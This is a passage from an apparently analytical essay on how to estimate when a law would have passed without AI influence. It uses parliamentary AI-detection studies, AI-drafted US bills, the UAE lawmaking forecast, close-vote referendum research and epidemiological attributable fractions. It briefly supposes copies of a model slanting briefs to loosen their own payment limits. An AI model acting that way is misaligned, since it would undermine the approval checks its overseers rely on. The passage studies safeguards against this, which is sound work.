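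The classifier correctly labelled 95.0% of UK paragraphs and 97.2% of Swedish paragraphs outside its training data. It misclassified 6.2% of human-written paragraphs as AI-written in the British set and 4.3% in the Swedish set. Suvanto and colleagues applied it to 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions from 2021 to April 2026. They first classified each text as a whole. In a second test, they classified each paragraph separately, kept only the confident results, and flagged a text if at least one paragraph was classified as AI-written.

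| Share of texts flagged | Earliest period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.13% (2021) | 2.1% (2026) |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% (2021) | 15.5% (2026) |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% (2021–22) | 6.5% (2025–26) |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% (2021–22) | 9.4% (2025–26) |

The earliest periods show how often the tests make errors, since almost nobody in parliament could have been using a chatbot then. In those periods, the whole-text test made one mistake in each country. The paragraph test is noisier. Its British rate rose to 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. Chance or changing vocabulary may therefore also explain a little of the later increase, but it is hard to see how either could explain a rate of 15.5%.

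None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The classifier does not measure how much of a text a model wrote, and it treats Gemini and GPT as one category, so it cannot identify which model was involved. Written statements and motions do not change the law by themselves, and Suvanto and colleagues did not follow the motions to a vote. Their results are strong evidence that AI wording has entered parliamentary documents, but they contain no information about the timing of laws.

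### Bills in the United States

The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of American state legislative staff said they had used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% in 2024. Kansas legislators told KMUW that they use chatbots to summarise bills before a hearing or to read up on unfamiliar subjects (*Some Kansas lawmakers use AI chatbots in the Statehouse*, 2026). Nick Hoheisel, for example, pastes in language from a bill to find out which other states have something similar. Although a chatbot can shorten this kind of research, his own bill to set up a task force on AI stalled in the 2026 session because more time was needed to settle who would sit on the task force.

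The clearest case of AI text becoming law is from Arizona. A state representative there used AI to help draft a bill on deepfakes that was later signed, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*. But the representative wanted the bill anyway, and a human drafter might have had the text ready in time for the same vote, in which case AI did not make the law pass any sooner.

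There are several examples of members of Congress using AI, but fewer of AI affecting lawmaking. In 2023 Ted Lieu, a congressman from California, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue treats the resolution as an oddity that preceded routine use. In June 2026 the words "Claude responded" appeared in the published description of an amendment to the defence bill by Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Luna replied that her staff had used AI only to check the summary's spelling and grammar. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that House rules would have let Claude write the amendment too. If Luna's account is correct, using AI did not change the law's text.

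Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes how a group of House Republicans used the tool to help prepare $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The Byrd Bot generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which budget bills must satisfy if they use a special procedure called reconciliation. A bill might pass sooner if the tool prevented a round of objections, but in January 2026 the group had only a proposal.

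Other evidence suggests that AI can slow legislation down. In August 2026 Politico interviewed eight current and former officials about the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into statutory text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff and outside groups now send the office drafts from Claude and ChatGPT, and that someone who has advised the office said repairing them takes longer than starting afresh. MixNews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026) lists typical faults from the same interviews, such as citing the wrong section of the US Code, or defining "state" as one of the fifty states, which may accidentally exclude the District of Columbia from a federal programme. NV's *U.S. lawmakers increasingly use AI to write legislative proposals* adds that the repairs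 risk delaying legislation. An AI that drafted the payment amendment badly could therefore postpone it, and delaying a law matters for discounting as much as hastening it does.

The interviews don't show how many days any bill was delayed, and the office had other troubles. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) blames a long erosion of expertise in Congress. Stan notes that the office's lawyers have on average 22% less experience than in the 2019–20 Congress. The office received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the current Congress, early in 2025, 72% more than two years before. But that count doesn't separate requests that involved AI from the rest.

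MixNews points out that members who tire of waiting could introduce AI drafts without sending them to the lawyers. That would speed up introduction, though not necessarily passage. In the 2023–24 Congress the office prepared 30,494 bills and members introduced 10,564. Faster drafting does not bring a law forward if the bill is never introduced. So far, nobody has identified any measure put to a vote in either chamber as wholly AI-written.

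Government agencies may be able to move faster than legislatures, since they can often change their own rules without a legislative vote. McQue reports that Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered every state agency to use an AI tool in a drive to cut regulation by a third. That target concerns how much regulation is cut, and gives little indication of when those rules would otherwise have been removed.

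### The forecast from the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is the only government to have published a prominent estimate of how much AI would speed up lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", an AI system that would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and regularly suggest updates. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* forecast that the system would accelerate lawmaking by up to 70% by saving time on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. A month later, UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) predicted that the lawmaking cycle would take weeks instead of months, with human legislators still approving every law.

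Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech in Dubai about the system by Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general. According to the report, the government is still developing the system, hopes to offer it to federal and local bodies in 2027, and will have specialists review its drafts. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026) describes the 70% forecast as an aim. The government has also launched a separate AI adviser for the cabinet, which Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, says is meant to make decisions faster. No measurement of time saved seems to have been published for either project.

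"70% faster" would be ambiguous even if it had been measured. It could mean that a ten-month process takes three months, or that it runs at 1.7 times its old speed and takes nearly six. The time saved also depends on how much of the process AI speeds up. If drafting takes 2 of the 20 months from a bill's proposal to its passage, cutting drafting time by 70% brings the law forward by 1.4 months, or 7% of the total. The Emirati figure is so large because it covers the whole cycle.

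A comparison with the pace of lawmaking a decade ago would also credit AI with gains that officials had made earlier. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reported in January 2026 that the country had already updated 90% of its federal legislation, in a reform that came before the new system. And if the system itself finds a gap in the law and proposes a bill to fill it, there is no human timetable to compare with. Officials might have noticed the gap a year later or never, so measuring only how much faster the bill moved through the process would miss most of the AI's influence.

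### AI systems and AI companies

The Emirati government wrote its white paper on the project with PwC, a consultancy, and Presight, an AI company, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). Discounting applies to influence by an AI, such as a draft that the finished system suggests to legislators, but not to influence by a company, such as advice from Presight's employees. If an AI company's staff persuade legislators to raise the payment limit, the company's AI may gain from the change but did not cause it, so the no-influence path still includes the company's lobbying.

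The two kinds mix when lobbyists have an AI write for them. In an early test, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had a model from before ChatGPT's rise pick out bills relevant to a company and draft letters to their sponsors. MixNews reports that by 2026 lobby groups were using chatbots to write the text of bills. The AI's effect should then be measured against what the same lobbyists would have sent without it. If they would have sent a similar letter a week later, the AI has probably changed little, however much the lobbying as a whole achieved.

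Less has been observed about public consultation. Nay cites coverage of bots that swamped an American regulator's comment system in 2017, but those bots did not use today's language models. The Emirati system is supposed to take account of public opinion, so AI would help determine what legislators hear from the public. No one has yet shown how that affects the timing of a law.

### What one copy knows about the others

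An AI can discount its influence only if it knows it had any. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a copy asked to send 20,000 in year 3 normally has no record of a brief that another copy wrote in year 0. If the copy assumes there was no influence, it will use the higher limit, and the discount will fail even though no copy was dishonest.

Legislators are not filling this gap by disclosing their use of AI. No text in the British and Swedish sample included such a disclosure, Luna's case came to light through a copying error, and a congressional staffer told Politico that the subject is taboo. An AI developer could search its conversation records for drafts, where its privacy rules allow, but the records would not show whether a legislator rewrote the drafts or put them in a bill.

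Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, propose that policymakers disclose where and how they used a model, in more detail when it contributed to the substance and not only the wording. Someone could use these disclosures to compile a list of affected laws and give it to every copy of the model. The disclosures would not include the date each bill would have passed without the model, so each entry would also need a forecast of that date, recorded when the draft went out.

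### Removing one system or all of them

Even if every copy knew exactly what it and the others had written, it would still face the question that came up with *Baker v Willoughby*, whether the no-influence path leaves out one system or all AI. Let $D(S)$ be the year in which the amendment passes if the AI systems in the set $S$ take part, and let $N$ be all the systems that actually did. The delay due to system $i$ alone is

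$$D(N\setminus\{i\})-D(N),$$

while the delay due to AI as a whole is

$$D(\varnothing)-D(N).$$

These can differ greatly. In the table, two systems from different companies, A and B, both help with the payment amendment, which passes in year 1.

| | Year of passage without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system would have been enough | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 |
| The amendment needed both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

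In the first row, each system alone brought the amendment forward by about five weeks, but together they brought it forward by four years. Both may send the 20,000 in year 3 if each discounts only its own influence, but both must ask for approval if each discounts all AI influence. In the second row, each system alone accounts for the full four years, perhaps because A drafted the bill and B found a fatal error in it. Adding their separate effects gives eight years, twice the actual change.

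Kansas looks more like the first row. Its legislators use ChatGPT, Copilot and other services, so they could switch if one disappeared, but the replacement might write a different bill. When Ricaud and Galushko had models draft constitutions for AI agents, each model family's drafts had their own recurring emphases. One family devoted half its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while another devoted only 12%. Without A, B might have recommended a limit of 40,000, which would have changed the law's content as well as its date.

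Removing a single system fits the concern about incentives because it measures what that system gains by its own choice. It works badly for copies of one model. If one copy slants its briefs, the others probably do too, so removing just one may change nothing because the rest would still have carried the amendment. Removing all the copies together makes more sense. Competing models that behave similarly raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

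Discounting all AI influence would close this loophole, and no copy of the AI would need to know which copies had helped. But the date a law would have passed without AI becomes harder to estimate each year, as fewer legislatures that work without AI remain for comparison. This approach would also delay an AI's use of freedoms from laws it had nothing to do with. If AI cut the passage of every bill from 20 months to 14, an AI that discounted all AI influence would wait six months before using any new legal freedom, including freedoms that no AI had argued for.

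## What close votes show about laws that would have passed later

Comparing legislatures that use AI with those that don't could show how much sooner laws pass on average, but not when a particular law would otherwise have passed. An AI needs that date to treat the law as delayed. Close votes offer better evidence, because a measure that narrowly lost is very similar to one that narrowly won, and anyone can look up what happened to the losing measure afterwards. Most of the votes researchers have studied this way are American referendums. The studies don't concern AI, so we can only infer how they apply to laws that an AI brought forward.

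### Ten places with the same average

Suppose ten places are considering the higher payment limit. Without AI, one would adopt it in year 1, another in year 2, and so on up to year 10. With AI briefs, the ten dates run from year 0 to year 9. Researchers know both sets of dates, perhaps because they observed ten very similar places that had no AI, but they don't know which of the dates without AI belongs to which place.

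The briefs may have led every place to pass the law one year earlier. Or they may have led a single place to pass it in year 0 instead of year 10 and had no effect on the other nine.

| | Every place moved by one year | One place moved by ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dates without AI | Years 1 to 10 | Years 1 to 10 |
| Dates with AI | Years 0 to 9 | Years 0 to 9 |
| Average delay | 1 year | 1 year |
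| Share of laws that AI hastened | 100% | 10% |
| Delay in the place that acted in year 0 | 1 year | 10 years |
| Delay in the place that acted in year 5 | 1 year | None |

Many mixtures of the two are also possible. If the briefs never postponed a law, the place due to act in year 1 must have acted in year 0 or year 1. Either way, the place due in year 2 had two dates left, and so did each later place up to the one due in year 9. The last place took the remaining date. That makes $2^9 = 512$ ways to pair the dates, and the delays add up to ten years in each.

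An AI in the place that acted in year 5 might have to send 20,000 six months later. If the briefs brought every place's law forward by one year, an AI that treats the law as delayed has to ask for approval, because the limit would have stayed at 10,000 until year 6. If they brought forward only one other place's law, they made no difference here and the AI can pay. More data would not show which explanation is right, because both would fit equally well even if a thousand places adopted the limit each year instead of one. A randomised experiment would not show it either, since it would make the two sets of dates comparable without showing which dates belong to the same place.

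### The same problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists ran into this problem in lawsuits over hazardous exposures, where a court may want to know the probability that the exposure caused a particular person's illness. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, imagine a group of former soldiers who were near a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, six in the last five years. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases.

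The radiation may have made everyone's leukaemia arrive five years early. Without it, the last six people to fall ill would have stayed well until after the 20 years, and the other 18 would have fallen ill later within that period, so the radiation harmed all 24. Alternatively, it may have caused mutations in six people and done nothing to the rest, so that it harmed only six. Both explanations predict 24 cases instead of 18. Greenland and Robins point out that studying more people would not help to choose between them, and that only strong assumptions about the biology could.

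They sort the cases by what the exposure did. $A_0$ is the number of cases whose date it did not change. $A_1$ is the number it brought forward that would still have occurred within the period, and $A_2$ is the number that would not have occurred by the end of it. If $M$ is the total number of cases, then

$$\text{excess fraction}=\frac{A_2}{M},\qquad \text{etiologic fraction}=\frac{A_1+A_2}{M}.$$

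The etiologic fraction is the share of cases that the exposure helped to cause. In the leukaemia example, the excess fraction is 6/24, or 25%, under either explanation. The etiologic fraction is 100% if the radiation brought every case forward, but 25% if its only effect was to cause mutations in six people.

For legislation, $A_1$ counts the laws that AI hastened but that would otherwise still have passed before the study ended. $A_2$ combines laws that would never have passed without AI and laws that would have passed only after the study ended. In a ten-year study, a law that would have passed 15 years later is therefore indistinguishable from one that would never have passed.

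The excess fraction can also fall to zero over a long enough period. Greenland and Robins give the example of everyone born in the United States in 1860 who developed rabies. The disease killed them all, but all of them would have died within 120 years anyway, so by then the excess is zero. Similarly, a researcher who looked at the ten places only at the end of year 10 would find the higher limit everywhere, with or without AI, and might conclude that the briefs had done nothing. The etiologic fraction has the opposite fault, because it counts a death ten seconds early as much as one 70 years early.

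Robins and Greenland (1989), in *Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions*, use comparisons of survival to derive upper and lower bounds on the share of cases that an exposure brought forward. The same reasoning applies to the ten places. In year 0, one place has the higher limit, and none would have had it without AI, so the briefs hastened at least one law. The dates don't rule out that they hastened all ten.

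In *Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost*, Hammitt, Morfeld and colleagues (2020) show that if a hazard multiplies the death rate by $R$, the share of deaths it brings forward can be as small as about 0.37 times $(R-1)/R$ and as large as one. Suppose AI doubled the yearly rate at which places adopt the higher limit, never postponed it anywhere, and every place adopted it in the end. Then $(R-1)/R$ is one half, so AI hastened at least 18% of the adoptions and possibly all of them. Hammitt and colleagues add that data from randomised trials can't determine the number of hastened deaths either.

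The average delay is easier to find. According to Robins and Greenland (1991), in *Estimability and estimation of expected years of life lost*, an unbiased study can estimate the average years of life lost among everyone exposed to a hazard, but it can't in general estimate the average among people who died at a given age or of a given cause. For laws, the date of enactment corresponds to age at death, and the table above shows the same difficulty, since the place that acted in year 0 may have acted one year early or ten years early.

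The route by which a law passed corresponds to the cause of death. Some places whose legislatures raised the limit might otherwise have raised it later by referendum, so a researcher who compared only the legislative votes would get the delay wrong. Such errors can be large. In *Years of Life Lost due to exposure*, Morfeld (2004) constructed data for 100,000 men in which a hazard brought every lung cancer death forward by five years. A published method gave an estimate of 86,373 years of life lost through lung cancer, although the true figure could not exceed 50,509.

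Morfeld illustrates the problem by imagining pairs of perfectly matched twins, with one twin in each pair exposed and the other not. In two such pairs, the total loss is $2n$ years whether both exposed twins die $n$ years early or one dies $2n$ years early and the other loses nothing. Anyone who knows which twins belong together can tell these cases apart, but ordinary health records don't contain that information. A legislature has no twin, but an accurate simulation of it without the AI's briefs would serve as one, which is why the policy baseline in the formal models requires so much.

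Estimates of deaths from air pollution raise the same problem. Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants*, accept that counts of premature deaths are ambiguous and prefer years of life lost. They say they never meant their counts to refer to identifiable individuals. Someone measuring AI's effect on legislation as a whole could likewise report only the total delay, but an AI that has to make a payment in one place needs the delay for that place.

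### How a close vote helps

The actual dates differed in the ten places, so nobody could match them with the dates on the no-influence path. Close votes remove this part of the problem because every measure starts at the same point. If 100 measures won by a handful of votes and 100 lost by a handful, chance largely determined which ones won, so what later happened to the losers shows what would have happened to the winners if they had lost. If 20 of the losers pass five years later, then about 20 of the winners became law five years sooner than they would have after a defeat, though nobody can say which 20.

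Researchers call this method a regression discontinuity design. They plot some later outcome against the vote margin and look for a jump at the threshold for passing. Measures with 70% support differ from measures with 30% support in many ways, but measures with 50.1% and 49.9% should be much alike except for the result. A jump at the threshold is therefore the effect of passing. The method would mislead if someone could manipulate which close measures passed, or if places just above the threshold differed from places just below it in some other way, so researchers test for both.

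Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, used this design to produce what he describes as the first systematic evidence on how long policy choices last. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reprints his abstract. He traced more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Each result fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. He recorded whether the policy or a version of it was in place in each later year.

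After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. He estimates that passing raises the chance that a policy is in place by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and even 100 years. Many of the policies that barely failed passed within the first few years or decades, and then the share in place levelled off.

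Suppose an AI's brief had tipped one of these votes. Without the brief, the law might well have passed later, and if so, probably fairly soon. If it had not passed within a few decades, it probably never would have. A single figure such as four years therefore describes the delay after a close vote poorly, because some of these laws pass soon and a large share never pass.

The two percentages don't determine how many policies are in place because of the vote. Suppose, in round figures, that 80% of policies are in place after a win and 40% after a defeat. If winning a vote never harms a policy's later prospects, 40% of policies would be in place after either result, 40% only after a win, and 20% after neither. But an early win might provoke a reaction that gets the policy repealed, when the same policy passed later would have lasted. If this happened as often as the figures allow, 20% would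 be in place after either result, 60% only after a win, and 20% only after a defeat.

| In place after 100 years | If winning never harms a policy | If winning harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| After a win or a defeat | 40% | 20% |
| Only after a win | 40% | 60% |
| Only after a defeat | 0% | 20% |
| After neither | 20% | 0% |

Between a quarter and a half of the policies that barely passed and are still in place a century later would be in place by then even if they had lost the vote. Freitas-Groff found only slight signs that policies provoke reactions of any kind, which makes the higher figure more plausible. But even if the figure is half, an AI that had tipped these votes and treated the resulting laws as delayed would still be following the old rule in half of the cases a century later.

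A gap of 40 percentage points that lasts for a century gives each policy, on average, about 40 extra years in place, many times the speed-up of around five years that advocates often assume. As with the ten places, the average doesn't distinguish a policy that would have passed three years later from one that would never have passed.

### Why narrow failures often stay failures

Freitas-Groff attributes the persistence to fading attention. A question tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then returns to normal, so supporters of a failed measure don't revive it and opponents of a successful one don't get it repealed. He found no evidence that voters change their minds to suit a new policy, or that policies build their own support. *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a summary of his dissertation by Stanford's social science institute (IRISS), describes a game-theoretic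 model in which policies persist because political interest varies over time.

Other patterns in his data fit this explanation. Policies were less persistent if they had received more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people. They were also less persistent if he expected them to attract more interest after the vote, though the difference was not dramatic. A policy's importance, measured by his five-point rating of its impact or by official forecasts of its effect on public finances, did not predict how long the result would last. Results were similar across subjects and political leanings.

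An amendment about approval for payments is unlikely to get much news coverage. If it narrowly failed, its supporters might move on and never reintroduce it, even if most legislators would still have voted for it. An AI that tips the vote on an obscure bill is therefore more likely to have brought the law about than one that tips the vote on a famous bill. A well-drafted brief may also have the most influence on an obscure bill, since fewer other people will be writing to legislators about it.

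Freitas-Groff concludes that the few people who propose policies have a great deal of control over what the law ends up being. This suggests that whether a sponsor had a second bill ready for the next session, or a business group had set aside money for another campaign, is better evidence of how much later a particular law would have passed than general support for a higher limit. Nobody seems to have tested how well such signs predict the date of a later attempt.

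These referendums may also be a poor guide to future votes, because nearly all of them took place before a chatbot could draft a replacement bill in minutes. If faster drafting makes sponsors more willing to try again, delays will shorten on a no-influence path that leaves out one AI system but keeps the others, but not necessarily on one that leaves out all AI.

### Legislatures and popular measures

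Legislators can bargain over a bill, while voters in a referendum can only accept or reject the measure as written. Freitas-Groff therefore also collected data on legislation in Congress and on referendums in other countries, and used existing data on state legislation. These samples are much smaller and cover shorter periods, but he found similar persistence in them.

When he looked more closely at individual cases, he found one difference in Congress, where proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form. He found something similar for taxes, and suspects that defeat is less final when a policy is easy to adjust. A payment limit is a single number, so it is about as easy to adjust as a law can be.

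Another doubt about the close votes is that most laws pass by wider margins. In the payment example, a majority would have raised the limit in year 5 without the AI, possibly by a wide margin. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) describes this problem in a study of votes on school spending. Narrowly approving extra spending raised local house prices, but a vote that was not close could have an effect of a different size or even in the opposite direction. Places where one side wins easily may differ from evenly divided places in ways that researchers can't observe.

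Freitas-Groff's main method can't measure the effect of a decisive vote, because a policy with 60% support has no nearly identical counterpart that failed. In a later version of the paper, he ran a simulation that held voters' support for each policy constant and randomly assigned policies to pass or fail. For policies with more than 55% support, the effect of passing was about 25% smaller after 100 years than it was overall (30 points instead of 40, for example), since popular policies are more likely to pass eventually.

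A few states require more than a simple majority, so a measure there can fail with well over half the vote. Measures that failed this way had similar histories to other failed measures, though they were perhaps more likely to pass later, especially in the first ten years. The data are too noisy to be confident, and the comparison is imperfect because the next attempt had to clear the same high threshold.

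The simulation's results depend on assumptions about when people revive or abandon a policy. If those results are roughly right, a policy's popularity is weaker evidence than one might expect that it would have passed soon anyway. An AI could not assume that a higher limit was only a year or two away just because 60% of legislators favored it.

### When supporters try again

Defeat at the polls is far from final in at least one field. American towns often need voters' approval to borrow money or raise a tax, for instance to buy farmland and keep it from development. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) covers 1,640 such votes in 1,031 municipalities between 1988 and 2012. Of these municipalities, 351 held more than one vote.

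The study also compares narrow wins with narrow defeats. Over the next five years, towns where a measure barely failed held an average of 0.47 more land votes than towns where one barely passed, and approved 0.28 more measures. Supporters moved quickly, and about 0.3 of the 0.47-vote difference appeared within one year. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

Gill and colleagues checked whether the comparison was fair. Towns that narrowly passed land preservation had similar incomes and levels of education to towns that narrowly rejected it, and the results did not bunch on the winning side. A conventional comparison of all the towns gave an answer that was off by a factor of about ten, because it mixed the effect of winning the vote with the effect of how much each town already liked open space.

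Gill and colleagues interpret their results as showing that nearly half of towns try again after a defeat and more than a quarter eventually succeed. This slightly overstates the results. The 0.47 and 0.28 are differences between losing and winning towns, some winning towns also held further votes, and a single town can hold several. As they acknowledge in a note, the design can't show whether losing towns held more votes than they otherwise would have or winning towns held fewer. The figures are good evidence that defeat leads to more attempts than victory does, but they are not the share of failed measures that later pass.

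Both studies fit a pattern in which defeated measures that eventually pass mostly do so early. Supporters who want to try again usually do it while people still remember the last campaign. An AI that tipped a close vote might learn a lot by watching what the sponsors of similar failed bills do over the next few years. If they try again at once and win, it is more plausible that the AI's law would have passed after a short delay anyway. If several sessions pass and none of them has tried again, the law probably would not have passed without the AI.

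However, a second attempt is easier for a land vote than for a payment bill. A town can put another request on the ballot at the next election, and roughly three quarters of referendums pass. Supporters of a payment bill may have to find a new sponsor, get through committees again and wait for a place in the calendar.

A more basic weakness is that the data don't show whether the second vote concerned the same land. If voters reject a bond to buy one farm and two years later approve a bond to buy another, the town has not adopted the original measure two years late. The second vote may be a fair substitute for the first as part of a general policy of preserving land, but not for the owner of the first farm.

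### From being in place to having passed

Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy was in place, but the delay depends on when it would have passed. If legislators or voters later repeal a law, its absence doesn't mean the delay was long. Suppose the higher payment limit narrowly fails in year 1, passes in year 4, and is repealed in year 30 after a scandal. In year 100 it counts as not in place, although the delay was only three years.

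The share of narrow failures that ever passed must therefore be higher than the share still in place, though how much higher is uncertain. About a fifth of the policies that barely passed were no longer in place after 100 years. If policies that passed at a later attempt disappeared at the same rate, then 40% in place would mean that $0.4/0.8 = 50\%$ had passed at some time. The real figure is probably a little lower, because policies that passed later had less time to be repealed. This rough estimate suggests that about half or more of the narrow failures never became law within the century.

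For some purposes, whether a law would be in place at a given time matters more than when it would have passed. An AI that must send 20,000 in year 3 has to know whether the higher limit would be in force that year without its influence. It doesn't strictly need the date on which the limit would have changed. If the limit would have risen in year 2 and fallen again in year 35, the AI should go back to the lower limit in year 35, even though treating a law as delayed normally means accepting it for good once the later date has passed. The fall in year 35 would appear in a record of which policies were in place, but not in a record of when past policies were enacted.

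### A failed vote and a missing brief

The AI in the payment example brought a successful vote forward by four years. Without its influence, there would have been no vote during those four years, so a narrow defeat is an imperfect substitute for what would have happened.

A defeat can change a proposal's later chances. In the land votes, towns where a proposal had lost by less than ten percentage points improved their margin by 10.7 points at the next attempt. Gill and colleagues suggest that an unusually bad result may have been followed by a more typical one, or that voters may grow used to a proposal when they see it again. If familiarity helps, a place that has rejected a policy is closer to adopting it than a place that has never voted on it. But defeat could also discourage supporters, in which case the place that has never voted might be closer.

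Getting a proposal to a vote may matter more than winning the vote. The people behind a failed measure may propose it again, but if nobody had proposed it, there would have been no campaign to resume. Freitas-Groff estimates that successfully proposing a policy has about a 50% larger effect than passing one that others have already proposed, or around 60 percentage points instead of 40. The estimate assumes that a win has the same effect at the first attempt as at any later one, which he considers a fairly strong assumption.

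How well close votes represent the no-influence path therefore depends on what the AI's briefs did.

| What the briefs did | What would have happened without them | Likely error in using narrow failures as a guide |
|---|---|---|
| Tipped a vote that was going to happen anyway | The bill narrowly fails | Small |
| Persuaded legislators to take up an issue that nobody was pursuing | No bill and no vote | Delay looks too short |
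| Brought forward a vote that a secure majority would have won later | The bill passes on the later date | Delay looks too long |

The last row describes the payment example, where close votes are least informative. Even the simulation of popular policies compares passing with failing, rather than passing early with passing on schedule. If a committee had already scheduled the bill for year 5, that schedule would be far better evidence than the history of 800 referendums.

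### When a weaker version would have passed

Freitas-Groff counted a policy as in place if some version of it was. That makes sense for a study of whether voters' decisions last, but an AI has to apply a particular version. In the land votes, towns whose first measure failed cut the total funding they requested per resident by about 40% relative to towns whose first measure passed. The difference was smaller and less certain among close votes. On average, towns that lost the first vote never caught up in land funding.

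Suppose the AI's briefs tip a close vote on the payment amendment in year 1. Without them, the bill would have failed, and in year 4 legislators would have agreed on a limit of 30,000 and never changed it. Whether the AI hastened the law by three years or brought it about depends on what counts as the same law. A researcher who counts any version would say three years, while one who counts only the original text would say the delay is infinite, because that text would never have passed.

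The AI can avoid choosing between these answers by asking about the payment instead of the amendment. Let $L^0(t)$ be the limit at time $t$ on the no-influence path. For a payment of size $x$ that the actual amendment allows, the AI may act alone from

$$t^0(x)=\min\{t : L^0(t)\ge x\},$$

the earliest date on which the no-influence limit would have been high enough, assuming that nobody lowers the limit again. Here $t^0(20{,}000)$ is year 4. A payment of 40,000 has no such date, because the limit would never have reached that figure. An AI that treats the amendment as delayed would therefore ask for approval to send 20,000 in year 3, send the same amount without asking in year 5, and go on asking about 40,000 for as long as the old compromise would have lasted.

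This works because payment limits are numbers, which are easy to compare. Many compromises are harder to compare. The weaker bill might have kept the limit of 50,000 but applied it only to suppliers that the organisation had paid before, or required a yearly audit. The AI would then have to know both the terms and the date of a bill that nobody wrote, and the studies of close votes record neither.

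## Estimates of years gained, from advocates and programme evaluators

An organisation that wins a campaign for a law cannot observe when the law would have passed without the campaign. Some organisations still estimate how much earlier their law came, because donors and regulators want to know what their money achieved. Charities mostly guess the number of years, while California's energy regulator has a written procedure that uses a panel of experts. None of these estimates was made with AI in mind, so applying them to an AI is an inference.

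### A guess of eight years in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is a charity that tries to get lead paint off the market, because lead harms children's health and mental development. In 2020 it tested the main brands of paint in Malawi and found high levels of lead. Malawi already had a legal limit, but the Malawi Bureau of Standards had never enforced it, reportedly because nobody there knew that local paint contained lead. After LEEP shared its results, the Bureau agreed to enforce the limit. LEEP therefore hastened the enforcement of an existing rule, but estimating the effect raises the same problem as estimating the effect of hastening a law.

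LEEP (2021) compared a future in which enforcement begins after one year with one in which LEEP does nothing and enforcement begins after nine. LEEP calls the eight-year difference "a guess". It had some reason to expect a long wait, since the Bureau had indicated that it would not act without evidence and LEEP knew of nobody else working on the problem in Malawi. But those facts are as consistent with a difference of fifteen years as with one of eight.

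LEEP (2022) later said it expected to have brought forward regulation that would have come anyway. It measured the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each a year of healthy life lost, and counted 2.8 years of lost income as one DALY. It expected to prevent about 43,000 DALY-equivalents over 20 years for about $590,000, or roughly $14 each.

Wahl, an outside reviewer, built a separate model of the health effects at LEEP's request. The total in *LEEP Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* was well within a factor of two of LEEP's own. But Wahl kept the assumption that LEEP brought regulation forward by eight years, from 2033 to 2025, so the similar totals are not evidence for the eight-year figure.

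### Three years or twenty

LEEP recalculated the cost per DALY-equivalent for four, five and twelve years gained. It published no result for three years or twenty, but a simple formula gives a rough answer. Suppose the harm prevented each year grows steadily once enforcement begins, because only newly painted or repainted homes benefit. If enforcement starts $n$ years early, the gap between the two futures widens for $n$ years and then stays the same until LEEP stops counting after 20 years. The total benefit is then proportional to

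$$\frac{n^2}{2}+n(20-n)=20n-\frac{n^2}{2}.$$

The table scales this formula so that eight years gives LEEP's total of 43,000. Costs also rise with $n$, because LEEP counts government spending only for the years gained.

| Years gained | Benefit from the formula (DALY-equivalents) | Cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,000 | about $25 (estimated here) |
| 4 | 24,000 | $21 (LEEP) |
| 5 | 29,000 | $18 (LEEP) |
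| 8 | 43,000 | $14 (LEEP) |
| 12 | 56,000 | $12 (LEEP) |
| 20 | 67,000 | about $12 (estimated here) |

The formula ignores discounting and the growth of the paint market, which have opposite effects, but its results are within about a dollar of each of LEEP's published costs. Twenty years gives about 3.6 times the benefit of three years, at roughly half the cost per DALY-equivalent.

A donor would probably make the same decision at either end of this range. LEEP calculates that giving cash directly to poor households costs about $836 per DALY-equivalent. LEEP's estimate for its own work depends more on the share of children's lead exposure that comes from paint. If that share is 5% instead of the assumed 20%, the cost rises from $14 to $48.

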